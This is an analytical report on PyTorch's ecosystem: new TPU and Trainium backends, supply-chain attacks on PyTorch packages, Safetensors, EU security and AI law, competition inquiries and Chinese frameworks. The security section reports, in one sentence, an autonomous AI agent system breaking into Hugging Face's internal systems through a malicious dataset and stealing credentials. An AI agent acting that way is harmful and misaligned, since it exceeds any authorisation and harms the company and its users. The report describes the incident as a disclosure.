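Google keeps TorchTPU under its `google-pytorch` account on GitHub, and Amazon keeps TorchNeuron under `aws-neuron`. Anyone may copy and change TorchNeuron under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Amazon accepts outside contributions. But each company, as the account owner, decides who can merge changes. Google may well let Meta's engineers merge their work on TorchTPU, but the PyTorch Foundation's board can't require Google to do so.

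PyTorch's maintainers still control PrivateUse1, `torch.accelerator` and the dispatcher, and could change one of them in a way that breaks both backends. They have little reason to, since Meta uses TPUs and Amazon pays for much of PyTorch's testing. A start-up with a new chip has no such protection, but it can use the same extension point and only has to keep up with new versions of PyTorch.

A developer who traces a fault through TorchTPU may still reach the part of XLA that turns programs into TPU instructions. Google hadn't published that code as of November 2025. Amazon no longer needs PyTorch/XLA, but TorchNeuron still uses StableHLO, a format over which Google's maintainers had the final say in 2024. This probably gives Google little power over Amazon, which can keep using an existing version of the format.

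Most of the new code is outside PyTorch. Amazon credits the PyTorch community with creating the extension points it used. Google and its partners also added TPU support to related projects, including vLLM, Ray and Meta's TorchTitan. In version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers, a developer can load a model onto a TPU with `device_map="tpu"`.

TorchTPU began a few months before Meta lost its extra votes on the PyTorch Foundation's board, which fits the theory that chip makers invest more when no single company is in charge. But customers' complaints about having to learn JAX explain the project at least as well. Google also put the code in its own repository, where Meta's board votes had no effect.

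### Why Meta helped Google

Jana van Greunen, who directs PyTorch engineering at Meta, said the company has to run language models, advertising and recommendation systems on several kinds of chips. With TorchTPU, Meta can run its PyTorch code on TPUs without moving to JAX, which it didn't want to do, and can report problems directly to the engineers who can fix them.

Meta could also expect a better deal from Nvidia. *Google reportedly launches TorchTPU project to boost TPU compatibility with PyTorch*, Chang and Hsiao's summary of a December 2025 Reuters report, mentions both lower costs for running models and a stronger negotiating position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta plans to buy \$20 billion of GPUs and gets 3% off because it could credibly buy TPUs instead. It would save \$600 million, enough to pay 600 engineers \$1 million each. A small discount on an order of that size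 would easily cover Meta's share of the work.

Meta probably also had an interest in protecting PyTorch's position. If JAX were always the best way to use a TPU, every large TPU customer would have a reason to train its staff in Google's framework. TorchTPU removes much of that reason. Google could accept this because it earns money from TPUs whichever framework customers use.

Van Greunen also endorsed TorchNeuron when Amazon launched it. Meta designs its own MTIA chips, also buys from several suppliers, and doesn't run a public cloud like Google's or Amazon's, so a PyTorch that works on everyone's hardware suits it.

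### Does it still matter which framework a company uses?

The choice of framework matters much less than it did for a company that wants to run a popular model on TPUs. In 2023, the company had to choose between JAX and a PyTorch add-on that was often slow or incomplete. Now it can keep its PyTorch model and use vLLM on GPUs or TPUs. Google's cloud can also split requests between the two with llm-d, an open project that Google runs with Red Hat, IBM and others.

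A research group with its own CUDA kernels gains less, since it still has to rewrite them.

The company may also have fewer places to rent chips. It can rent Nvidia's GPUs from nearly every large cloud and move when one raises its prices, but only Amazon offers Trainium. If the company tunes a model for Trainium with NKI kernels, it can't take those kernels to Microsoft or Google, even though the model is ordinary PyTorch.

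This objection is weaker for TPUs because Google now sells them as well as renting them out, and Oracle plans to offer them too. But Google still decides who gets them first, so renting from Oracle wouldn't help much in a shortage. Nvidia has similar power over the supply of its GPUs.

TorchTPU and TorchNeuron make it easier for a company to return to Nvidia's GPUs. A company that moved from PyTorch to JAX on TPUs can keep using JAX when it returns to GPUs, but it would already have had to rewrite its code once. With the new backends, it can keep a single PyTorch program and change the device name again. However, it has to keep testing the program on GPUs and maintain its old CUDA kernels. If it stops doing so to save money, the GPU version may no longer run fast enough after a year or two to be a real alternative.

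## Security and legal responsibility for shared frameworks

Installing PyTorch also installs smaller packages that it needs, some from other suppliers. If an attacker replaces one of these packages, the developer's computer may run the attacker's code. Attackers have done this to PyTorch users, who then had to repair the damage on their own machines. European law now gives some duties to the organisations behind open-source software but puts most of the responsibility on companies that build the software into products.

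### The torchtriton package

PyTorch publishes nightly test builds alongside its stable releases. In December 2022, these builds were the only way to try the compiler planned for PyTorch 2.0. The compiler needed Triton, which PyTorch supplied from its own server in a package named torchtriton.

PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, but PyTorch hadn't registered that name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. An attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package, without having to break into PyTorch's servers. When developers installed a nightly build with the standard tool, pip, it found two packages with the same name and chose the one on PyPI.

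PyTorch (2022) reported that the package copied system settings, the keys developers use to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It did so only when a program loaded Triton, which PyTorch didn't do by default. Anyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30 was at risk, but users of the stable version were not. PyTorch did not estimate the number of victims.

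PyTorch's team learned of the package on the afternoon of December 30 and published a warning by the next day. It withdrew the affected builds, renamed its own package and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. Meta had announced PyTorch's transfer to the Linux Foundation three months earlier, but most maintainers still worked for Meta, so Meta probably paid for much of this work. Users had to check their machines and replace any stolen keys at their own expense. PyTorch's licence provides the software "as is" and excludes liability for damages.

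### Two malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning

Lightning AI's PyTorch Lightning library handles routine parts of a PyTorch training program. On April 30, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, 13 minutes apart, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. The code could steal a developer's credentials and use them to publish malicious versions of the developer's other projects.

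This attack was harder to avoid than the one in 2022, because the malicious versions had the library's real name and came from the usual place. Lightning AI told users to return to version 2.6.1, replace every password and key the code might have reached, and rebuild affected systems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces the company's advisory. When the advisory was last updated, on May 12, Lightning AI still hadn't established how the attackers had got in.

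The PyTorch Foundation doesn't host Lightning, so it had no authority over the library's releases, even though Lightning AI's chief technology officer chairs the foundation's Technical Advisory Council. Foundation staff and the council have together set up five working groups, including one on security. The security group can recommend better practices to companies like Lightning AI but can't impose them.

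### How a model file could run hidden code

Developers also download trained models from strangers, and for years these files carried a similar risk. PyTorch saved models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include function calls, so an attacker can make a file that looks like a model but runs a program when someone loads it. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* warns that such a file can give an attacker full control of the user's computer.

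Hugging Face developed Safetensors to store the numbers without any instructions. Each file begins with a short description of its contents. For the layer `nn.Linear(32, 10)`, the description could look like this:

```
{"bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [10],     "data_offsets": [0, 40]},
 "weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [10, 32], "data_offsets": [40, 1320]}}
```

"F32" means each number takes four bytes, so the 10 constants fill the first 40 bytes of the data and the 320 weights fill the next 1,280. (PyTorch stores the table of weights with its rows and columns swapped.) The loading program reads the numbers from these positions and doesn't need to call a function from the file.

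Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the Safetensors library. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found missing checks that let someone create a file valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed them. Hugging Face then began installing Safetensors automatically with its Transformers library and planned to make it the default for saving models.

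PyTorch also restricted pickle files through its `weights_only` setting, which blocks most function calls and has been the default since 2025. But in January 2026 a flaw allowed a malicious file to run code even with this setting on, according to Rankiteo's *PyTorch Vulnerability Allows Memory Corruption Leading to Remote Code Execution*. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. A file format that contains no instructions gives attackers fewer places to look for such flaws.

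Safetensors protects only the weights file. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems with a malicious dataset that exploited two features that let datasets run code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker stole credentials and reached several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no tampering with public models.

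### What changed when Safetensors joined the foundation

Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation on April 8, 2026. The Linux Foundation now holds its trademark and repository, and anyone can follow a documented path to becoming a maintainer. The two core maintainers from Hugging Face still lead the project day to day, and existing files work as before, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

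Moving Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation makes it harder for Hugging Face to change the project's terms alone, as it did with text-generation-inference, but doesn't make the format itself safer. A plan to use Safetensors in PyTorch's core for saving models could improve security more, because developers who have never heard of the format would then produce safer files. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), Hugging Face's Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut describe the goal as "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default".

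### The open-source steward in EU law

The main law on the security of such software is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. It also created a legal role, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use but don't sell them.

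Suppose a company sells a security camera that recognises faces with a PyTorch model. As the camera's manufacturer under the Act, the company is responsible for the whole product, including its copy of PyTorch, and has far more duties than PyTorch's steward. It must check that PyTorch is suitable and report any vulnerability it finds to PyTorch's maintainers.

| | Camera manufacturer | Steward of PyTorch | Start-up that submits one fix |
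|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Assess risks, check components and provide security updates, usually for at least five years | Publish a security policy and cooperate with authorities | None |
| What it must report | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | The same, but only in limited cases | Nothing |
| Reporting begins | September 11, 2026 | December 11, 2027 | Never |
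| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

When a steward has to report, it must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, argues that authorities can't demand a steward's risk assessments or a list of the software's components, because those duties belong to manufacturers.

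Stewards must report from December 11, 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* gives September 2026, but ENISA's date is more reliable because ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency and runs the reporting platform.

Article 64 of the Act sets the maximum fines for manufacturers and exempts stewards. According to ComplexDiscovery, fines appear to start only in December 2027. It advises checking the stewards' position in the corrected text, because a July 2025 correction changed the scope of the exemptions.

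The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on July 27, 2026. The guidance is not binding and did not change any duties or dates (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

### Who would be PyTorch's steward

Guidance from the Linux Foundation's LF Energy promises that the legal entities that host its projects will act as their stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act. For PyTorch, that probably means the Linux Foundation or its subsidiary LF Projects, so the PyTorch Foundation may not need to register separately. *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, a guide by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, says the Act's definition of a steward is broad enough to cover the Linux Foundation.

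This steward's reporting duties are less clear. The Act requires a steward to report exploited vulnerabilities only "to the extent that" it is involved in development, and the PyTorch Foundation's charter bars its board from managing the code. A steward must also report severe incidents that affect systems it provides for development, but Meta and Amazon pay for much of PyTorch's testing, and the Act doesn't specify whether machines that a member lends to a project count as the steward's.

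Meta also fits part of the definition of a steward, since it employs many of PyTorch's maintainers and has supported the project for years. But according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance identifies the steward as whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. PyTorch's foundation manages the repository, while maintainers from several companies decide what goes into it, so an authority investigating a serious failure might have to question both.

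The torchtriton attack shows how narrow the reporting duty is. If it happened in 2028, the steward could argue that none of its own systems had been involved, because the attacker had used PyPI, which the Linux Foundation doesn't run. An authority might reply that PyTorch's instructions sent users there. Even if the steward had to report the attack, the Act wouldn't make it pay the developers who lost their keys.

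A separate EU product liability law, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, lets people claim compensation for some kinds of harm caused by defective software. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and companies can't use it to recover their own losses.

Many of PyTorch's largest users don't have a manufacturer's duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for their main products. The Act generally doesn't cover a model that people use only through a website, because the company never supplies the software to them. Other EU security rules apply to cloud companies.

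### Could Google count as a manufacturer?

Google publishes TensorFlow and JAX for free and controls their development. It could be an open-source steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, since *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) includes among stewards companies that support open-source projects "without directly commercialising them". If JAX counted as a commercial product, Google would instead be its manufacturer.

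The Act gives some support for treating Google as JAX's manufacturer. Free software can count as commercial if its supplier uses it to earn money from other products or services, and Google recommends JAX for training large models on the TPUs it rents out. As the manufacturer, Google would have to assess JAX's risks and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. The maximum fine would be around \$10 billion, based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about \$400 billion.

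But anyone can run JAX on an Nvidia GPU without paying Google. The Act's introductory text also mentions stewards that publish open-source software "in a business context". If every indirect benefit made a company a manufacturer, hardly any company could be a steward. According to OSADL's *In which cases does the CRA apply when own software is offered* (2026), open software that a company publishes for use with its own products is probably commercial only if the company also charges for it separately. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, wrote this before the Commission's final guidance.

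Google is therefore more likely to be a steward than a manufacturer for TensorFlow and JAX. TorchTPU is a closer case because it is of little use without a TPU, which only Google makes. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which role Google has for each project.

### The AI Act's exemption for open tools

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. PyTorch isn't an AI system until someone trains a model with it, so the Act affects frameworks mainly through its rules for suppliers.

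The EU AI Act treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk. Article 25(4) requires a company that sells such software to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical help they will provide. The article exempts third parties that offer the public "tools, services, processes, or components" under an open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds its product with PyTorch therefore can't use this rule to demand documents from the PyTorch Foundation. It has to test PyTorch on its own or pay someone to do so.

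Nvidia's cuBLAS library is free to download but closed-source, so the exemption doesn't cover it. If cuBLAS counts as a component of the screening software, Nvidia could need a written agreement even though the PyTorch Foundation does not. The Act's introductory text also excludes from the exemption open-source components that a supplier monetises, which raises much the same question about Google as the Cyber Resilience Act does.

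The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify the rules for high-risk systems. The proposal did not change the exemption in Article 25(4). The delay would give the recruitment company more time to comply without adding any duties for PyTorch's developers.

### Can governments make AI policy through frameworks?

Since nearly all AI developers use the same few tools, a change to one of them can reach more people than a change at any single company. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell suggest that open-source machine-learning software could "serve as a lever for AI governance", and they want the software's communities to develop cautious norms about releasing powerful models. They don't design specific controls in their summary, but a reader who commented on it proposed adding safety methods to popular libraries so that more researchers would use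 them. The reader gave the example of TRL, a library for training language models on human feedback, but acknowledged that it could also help people build dangerous abilities into models.

Safetensors is the best example of a safer default that spread. Once Transformers installed it automatically, users didn't have to understand pickle to avoid the risk. They also had little reason to switch back, since EleutherAI reported that models loaded about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. A safety feature that slowed training by 10% would be much harder to establish as a default, because a lab that spends \$100 million on training could save about \$10 million by turning it off.

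Documentation could spread in a similar way. The AI Act encourages open-source developers to use model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training and limits. A framework can fill in part of the card from information it already has, such as the number of weights and the training settings. But it can't determine whether the developer had permission to use the data, or how the model will perform in a setting such as a hospital.

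The Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes for checking the security of open-source software. OpenSSF opposes any requirement for stewards to vouch for their projects, because this would shift responsibility from manufacturers to nonprofits. Its parent, the Linux Foundation, has an interest in that position. The objection is reasonable where volunteers write the software, but weaker for PyTorch, whose developers include employees of some of the world's richest companies.

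Compulsory reporting is much harder to build into a framework. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. PyTorch knows the size of every table it multiplies, so it could keep a rough count. Multiplying 64 examples by the weights of `nn.Linear(32, 10)` takes

$$2 \times 64 \times 32 \times 10 = 40{,}960$$

operations. The two multiplications on the way back bring the total to 122,880. A regulator could ask PyTorch's maintainers to add something like this:

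```
operations += 122_880
if operations > 1e25:
    notify_regulator()
```

A lab that didn't want to report could delete the last two lines. The licence allows this, and the largest labs have engineers who can maintain their own version of PyTorch. If the foundation changed the licence to forbid such changes, PyTorch would no longer be open source and would lose its special treatment under both EU laws. Developers could also keep using the last version released under the old licence.

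The counter could still be useful if the law required the lab to report. It would save an honest lab some work, and a lab that removed it would have a harder time claiming to have lost track. But because a lab can change its copy of PyTorch, a regulator trying to catch one that lies needs records the lab can't edit, such as the billing records of Amazon or another cloud company that rented it the chips.

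## Competition authorities and China's own frameworks

Governments have responded in two main ways to their countries' dependence on a few American companies for AI software, chips and cloud computing. Competition authorities in Britain, the European Union, the United States and France have investigated whether these companies have too much power over their customers. China has encouraged its own companies to build substitutes for everything from chips to frameworks. So far, neither response has much changed who uses or controls PyTorch.

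| Authority | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 | Remedy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | No formal cloud case; decision on Microsoft's business software due by February 13, 2027 | Voluntary changes by both companies |
| European Commission | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Both designated as "gatekeepers" on December 8 | Compliance due within six months |
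| US Federal Trade Commission | Cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff report published in January 2025 | None |
| French competition authority | Generative AI and Nvidia | Advisory opinion in June 2024; Nvidia investigation almost finished in July 2026 | None |

### Britain's cloud inquiry

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a broad inquiry into cloud computing in July 2025. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing, storage and networking in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year.

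The last figure is weak evidence by itself, because satisfied customers don't switch either. But the CMA also identified specific obstacles to switching. Cloud companies charged customers to move data out and designed similar services in incompatible ways, and customers' staff often lacked the skills to work with a second cloud. Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for its business software than it charged customers of its own cloud. The CMA calculated that a hypothetical 5% overcharge would have cost British customers about £500 million of the £10.5 billion they spent in 2024.

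The CMA did not object to the free credits that cloud companies give start-ups, but warned that they could become harmful if they grew. It also found that AI had not yet changed competition between cloud companies much. Only a small number of customers, mostly companies developing models, rented AI chips.

The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on their clouds. Both companies criticised the inquiry's report, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

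In March 2026 the board chose to negotiate instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies offered to let British customers move their data out free of charge for at least 180 days when they switch even one service to another cloud. They also offered to charge no more than cost for data that customers regularly send between clouds, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

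Suppose a British start-up keeps 100 terabytes on AWS and wants to move its PyTorch training to Azure. It no longer has to pay the transfer charge of about \$8,000, even if it leaves other services on AWS. But replacing any kernels it has written for Amazon's Trainium chips could cost far more.

Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* reports that the commitments to the CMA are not binding. Customers have somewhat firmer protection because both companies agreed to write the new transfer terms into their contracts. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, said voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact", according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*.

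The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that Amazon's associate general counsel, Andrew DeVore, called the talks "both productive and transparent". Microsoft argued in *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) that the cloud market "remains intensely competitive". It noted that Google, which had complained to the CMA, grew faster than Amazon or Microsoft in the last quarter of 2025. But Google started from a much smaller share, so it can grow faster for years without catching up.

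By October the CMA thought both companies could do more. In November it asked developers how they used Kubernetes and the systems that control who can access a cloud service, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Kubernetes is an open-source program for running software on many machines. It began at Google and, like PyTorch, now belongs to a foundation. The CMA is evidently willing to examine free software that affects how easily customers can switch cloud providers.

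The CMA also opened a formal case on Microsoft's business software, partly because Microsoft had made no real progress on its licence prices. The case covers products such as Windows and Office, not AI frameworks. In October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

### The EU names its first cloud gatekeepers

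The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. The European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services on December 8, 2026, after an investigation of just over a year.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a large company's service normally qualifies as an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Neither Amazon's AWS nor Microsoft's Azure met these thresholds, according to The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026), so the European Commission had to use other evidence to show that they were important gateways. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their leading position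 over nearly two decades, and technical features that make it hard for businesses to leave.

In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited role in customers' choices, but it expected that role to grow, so both findings could have been correct when they were made.

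Amazon said it would challenge the gatekeeper designation in court, and Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argued that companies don't rely on clouds to reach European consumers and that the EU should use its ordinary law against abuse of market power.

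The Chamber has a point that clouds differ from other gatekeepers. A traveller who books a hotel through an app store has chosen that store, but doesn't know which cloud runs the hotel's website. Still, if the hotel can't easily leave AWS, it depends on AWS whether or not its guests know. The Commission is separately investigating whether the Act's current duties work for clouds.

Microsoft's complaint about Google matters more for frameworks. CISPE (2025), an association of European cloud providers, had made a similar objection when the CMA left Google out of its proposed follow-up. Both authorities had a reason to leave Google out, since its share of the cloud market was much smaller, but it is the company with the most control over frameworks, chips and clouds together. A case that starts from cloud revenue is unlikely to cover how a company uses a framework to sell chips.

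### The US report on AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for competition law with the Justice Department, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to hand over information, and it published a staff report a year later.

The report found that the cloud companies obtained shares of their AI partners' revenue or profits, rights to be consulted about some decisions, and some exclusive rights. The AI companies had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff worried that the deals would make computing power and skilled engineers harder for competitors to obtain, raise the cost of switching, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about AI developers.

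Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and had encouraged investment across the industry. Two commissioners dissented from part of the report, which contained no accusations of lawbreaking and required no changes. Some of the restrictions have since weakened, and OpenAI now buys computing from Amazon as well as Microsoft.

The partnerships affect frameworks only indirectly. A regulator could void an exclusive contract, but the kernels Anthropic's engineers have written for Trainium and TPUs would still run only on those chips.

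### France, Nvidia and CUDA

France's competition authority came closest to examining the software that developers use. In its June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it warned that chip suppliers could raise prices, restrict supply or treat customers unequally. It also raised concerns about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The opinion was advisory. It recommended, among other things, that the European Commission consider applying the Digital Markets Act to cloud services that sell access to AI models.

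The authority has also investigated Nvidia itself. In September 2023 its officials searched the offices of a graphics-card company, which news reports identified as Nvidia. The investigation was almost complete by July 2026, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The authority hasn't said publicly whether CUDA is part of the case.

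Competition law is easier to apply to CUDA than to PyTorch, although both are free, because Nvidia owns CUDA, restricts its use by contract and earns money from the GPUs it runs on. If the French competition authority found Nvidia's ban on translating CUDA programs unlawful, it could order the company to remove the ban. That would do little for PyTorch users, who mainly need fast kernels for other chips.

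American investigators have focused on Nvidia's deals. LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026) reports that US authorities are asking whether Nvidia's hiring of executives from Groq, a rival chip designer, was a disguised takeover. In August, LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) described a possible lawsuit over Nvidia's financing for small cloud companies that buy its chips. After press reports of an earlier US investigation in 2024, Nvidia said that it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever suited them.

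### Why a free framework is hard to regulate

Competition authorities often begin by asking which products compete with each other. In a standard test, they imagine that one company controls a product and raises its price $p$ by 5%. If so few customers would leave that the increase is profitable, the product probably has no close substitutes. PyTorch's price is zero, and

$$1.05 \times 0 = 0,$$

so the test gives no answer.

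An authority can instead ask whether users would have alternatives if quality fell. If PyTorch's maintainers made the next version 5% slower, users could keep the old version or switch to a fork, which a competent company could probably publish within days. By this test, the maintainers seem to have little power over users, despite PyTorch's popularity.

Unlike users, a chip maker can't rely on a fork, and it would suffer if PyTorch's maintainers took three extra months to accept each of its changes. A competition authority examining PyTorch should therefore ask whether the maintainers can harm chip makers, as well as whether users can leave.

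The laws' definitions are another obstacle. The Digital Markets Act applies to a fixed list of services that includes cloud computing, search engines and operating systems but not machine-learning frameworks. British law is more flexible, since strategic market status can cover free digital products, but the company must have sales of more than £1 billion in Britain or £25 billion worldwide. Google easily meets this requirement, but JAX has few users compared with PyTorch. Meta also meets it but no longer owns PyTorch, which now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, whose revenue is far too low.

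Competition authorities can bring ordinary cases involving free products. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over Android, its mostly open-source phone software. Phone makers that wanted Google's closed Play app store had to install Google's search app and browser, and they couldn't sell phones with unapproved forks of Android. A court later reduced the fine to about €4.1 billion but upheld most of the decision.

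The equivalent for AI would be Google refusing to rent TPUs to customers who used a fork of JAX. There is no public evidence that Google has done this. If it did, an authority could investigate the contract much more easily than JAX's popularity.

### PaddlePaddle and MindSpore

The CMA wrote in March that the British government, not a competition authority, should decide how far the country depends on foreign technology. China's government had made that choice years earlier. Its economic plan for 2021 to 2025 named specialised AI chips and deep-learning frameworks as priorities.

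Baidu, best known for its search engine, released PaddlePaddle in 2016, a few months before Facebook released PyTorch. Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, phones and chips, followed with MindSpore in 2020. Both are free under the Apache 2.0 licence. PaddlePaddle runs on Nvidia's GPUs and several Chinese chips, including Baidu's own Kunlun. MindSpore also supports GPUs, but Huawei designed it mainly for its own Ascend AI chips.

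Baidu reported more than 23 million developers in September 2025, including those who use its ERNIE language models. That is over twice the number of CUDA developers Nvidia claims, so it can't be a count of people who regularly write PaddlePaddle code. In late 2024, Huawei reported about 11 million downloads of MindSpore over more than four years. PyPI now records several times that many downloads of PyTorch in a month. Automated downloads inflate such figures but can hardly explain a difference this large.

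Both frameworks have serious users. Baidu trained its ERNIE 4.5 models with PaddlePaddle. In January 2026 the Chinese AI company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image-generating model it trained with MindSpore on Ascend chips. The US had put Zhipu on its Entity List a year earlier, which made it harder for the company to buy American chips.

Baidu and Zhipu each trained a model without PyTorch, but they still needed it to reach other developers. Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 in PaddlePaddle and PyTorch versions. Zhipu gave instructions for running GLM-Image with Hugging Face's libraries, which use PyTorch.

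### How PyTorch runs on Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei doesn't require customers to use MindSpore. Its add-on torch_npu connects Ascend chips to PyTorch through the same extension point that Google and Amazon now use. A developer can place a small layer on an Ascend chip like this:

```
import torch, torch_npu
model = torch.nn.Linear(32, 10).half().to("npu")
```

The command `half()` converts the layer's numbers to 16 bits. When the layer receives 64 examples, PyTorch passes the multiplication to the add-on torch_npu, which calls CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. CANN contains kernels, a compiler, a language for writing new kernels, and software for exchanging data between chips. MindSpore also calls CANN.

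The arithmetic unit in each main core of an Ascend 910 multiplies 16-by-16 blocks. The 64 rows of examples make four blocks, the 32 inputs make two, and the 10 outputs have to fill one block of 16. The chip therefore needs

$$\frac{64}{16} \times \frac{32}{16} \times 1 = 8$$

block multiplications. Six of every 16 output columns are padding, so the unit wastes 37.5% of its work. A large language model has tables thousands of columns wide and wastes hardly anything this way. Its speed depends much more on how well Huawei's engineers have written the kernels and how quickly the chip can fetch data.

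Torch_npu can also redirect commands written for Nvidia's GPUs to Ascend chips, which lets some programs run almost unchanged. It can't convert custom CUDA kernels. In September 2025 Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year, though for the compiler it promised only open interfaces. Outside developers can improve an open kernel library, which they can't do with Nvidia's cuBLAS.

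Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation's top tier in October 2023, which gave it a seat on the governing board beside AMD, Nvidia and Google. Its engineers were already contributing to PyTorch. Huawei probably would not pay for that seat if its overriding aim were to replace PyTorch with its own framework, MindSpore. It makes money when customers buy Ascend chips, and many of those customers already have PyTorch programs that they probably want to run on them.

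### Why export controls stop chips but not published code

US export rules restrict a chip partly according to its "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. Since October 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have generally needed a licence for sale to China. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

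$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800.$$

The government can change its policy on these licences. In January 2026 it began considering sales of some faster chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case.

US export controls generally don't cover software that anyone can download and pass on, because they exclude "published" technology. This exclusion applies even to Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. American companies need a licence to supply listed companies with almost anything the controls cover, but the controls don't cover PyTorch's public code.

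This exemption has practical and legal reasons behind it. Nobody can take back the millions of copies of PyTorch that already exist, whereas Nvidia can refuse to ship a GPU. A US appeals court ruled in 2000 in *Junger v. Daley*, an encryption case, that the First Amendment protects source code. A government that tried to stop an American from publishing a framework would probably face the same argument.

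Closed software gets much less protection. CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia's licence limits copying and use, so it probably doesn't count as published. After the US put Huawei on the Entity List, Google could no longer supply its closed apps for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could keep using Android's open code. In 2020 two universities in Harbin lost access to MATLAB, an American program for engineering calculations, after the US put them on the list.

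The exemption also doesn't cover private help. Discussing unreleased products privately with Meta's PyTorch team would be much riskier legally for Huawei than for other GPU makers, because unpublished code and technical advice can require a licence. Huawei has access to everything in PyTorch's repository, but American chip makers may learn about upcoming changes sooner.

### Has China replaced PyTorch?

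China's replacements are mainly for the layers beneath PyTorch, and they are only partial. Ascend chips and CANN can replace Nvidia's GPUs and CUDA. Moore Threads, another Chinese chip maker, has its own PyTorch add-on. Developers could run DeepSeek's experimental version of V3.2 on Ascend chips from the day of its release in September 2025, using an Ascend add-on for vLLM, which is itself built on PyTorch.

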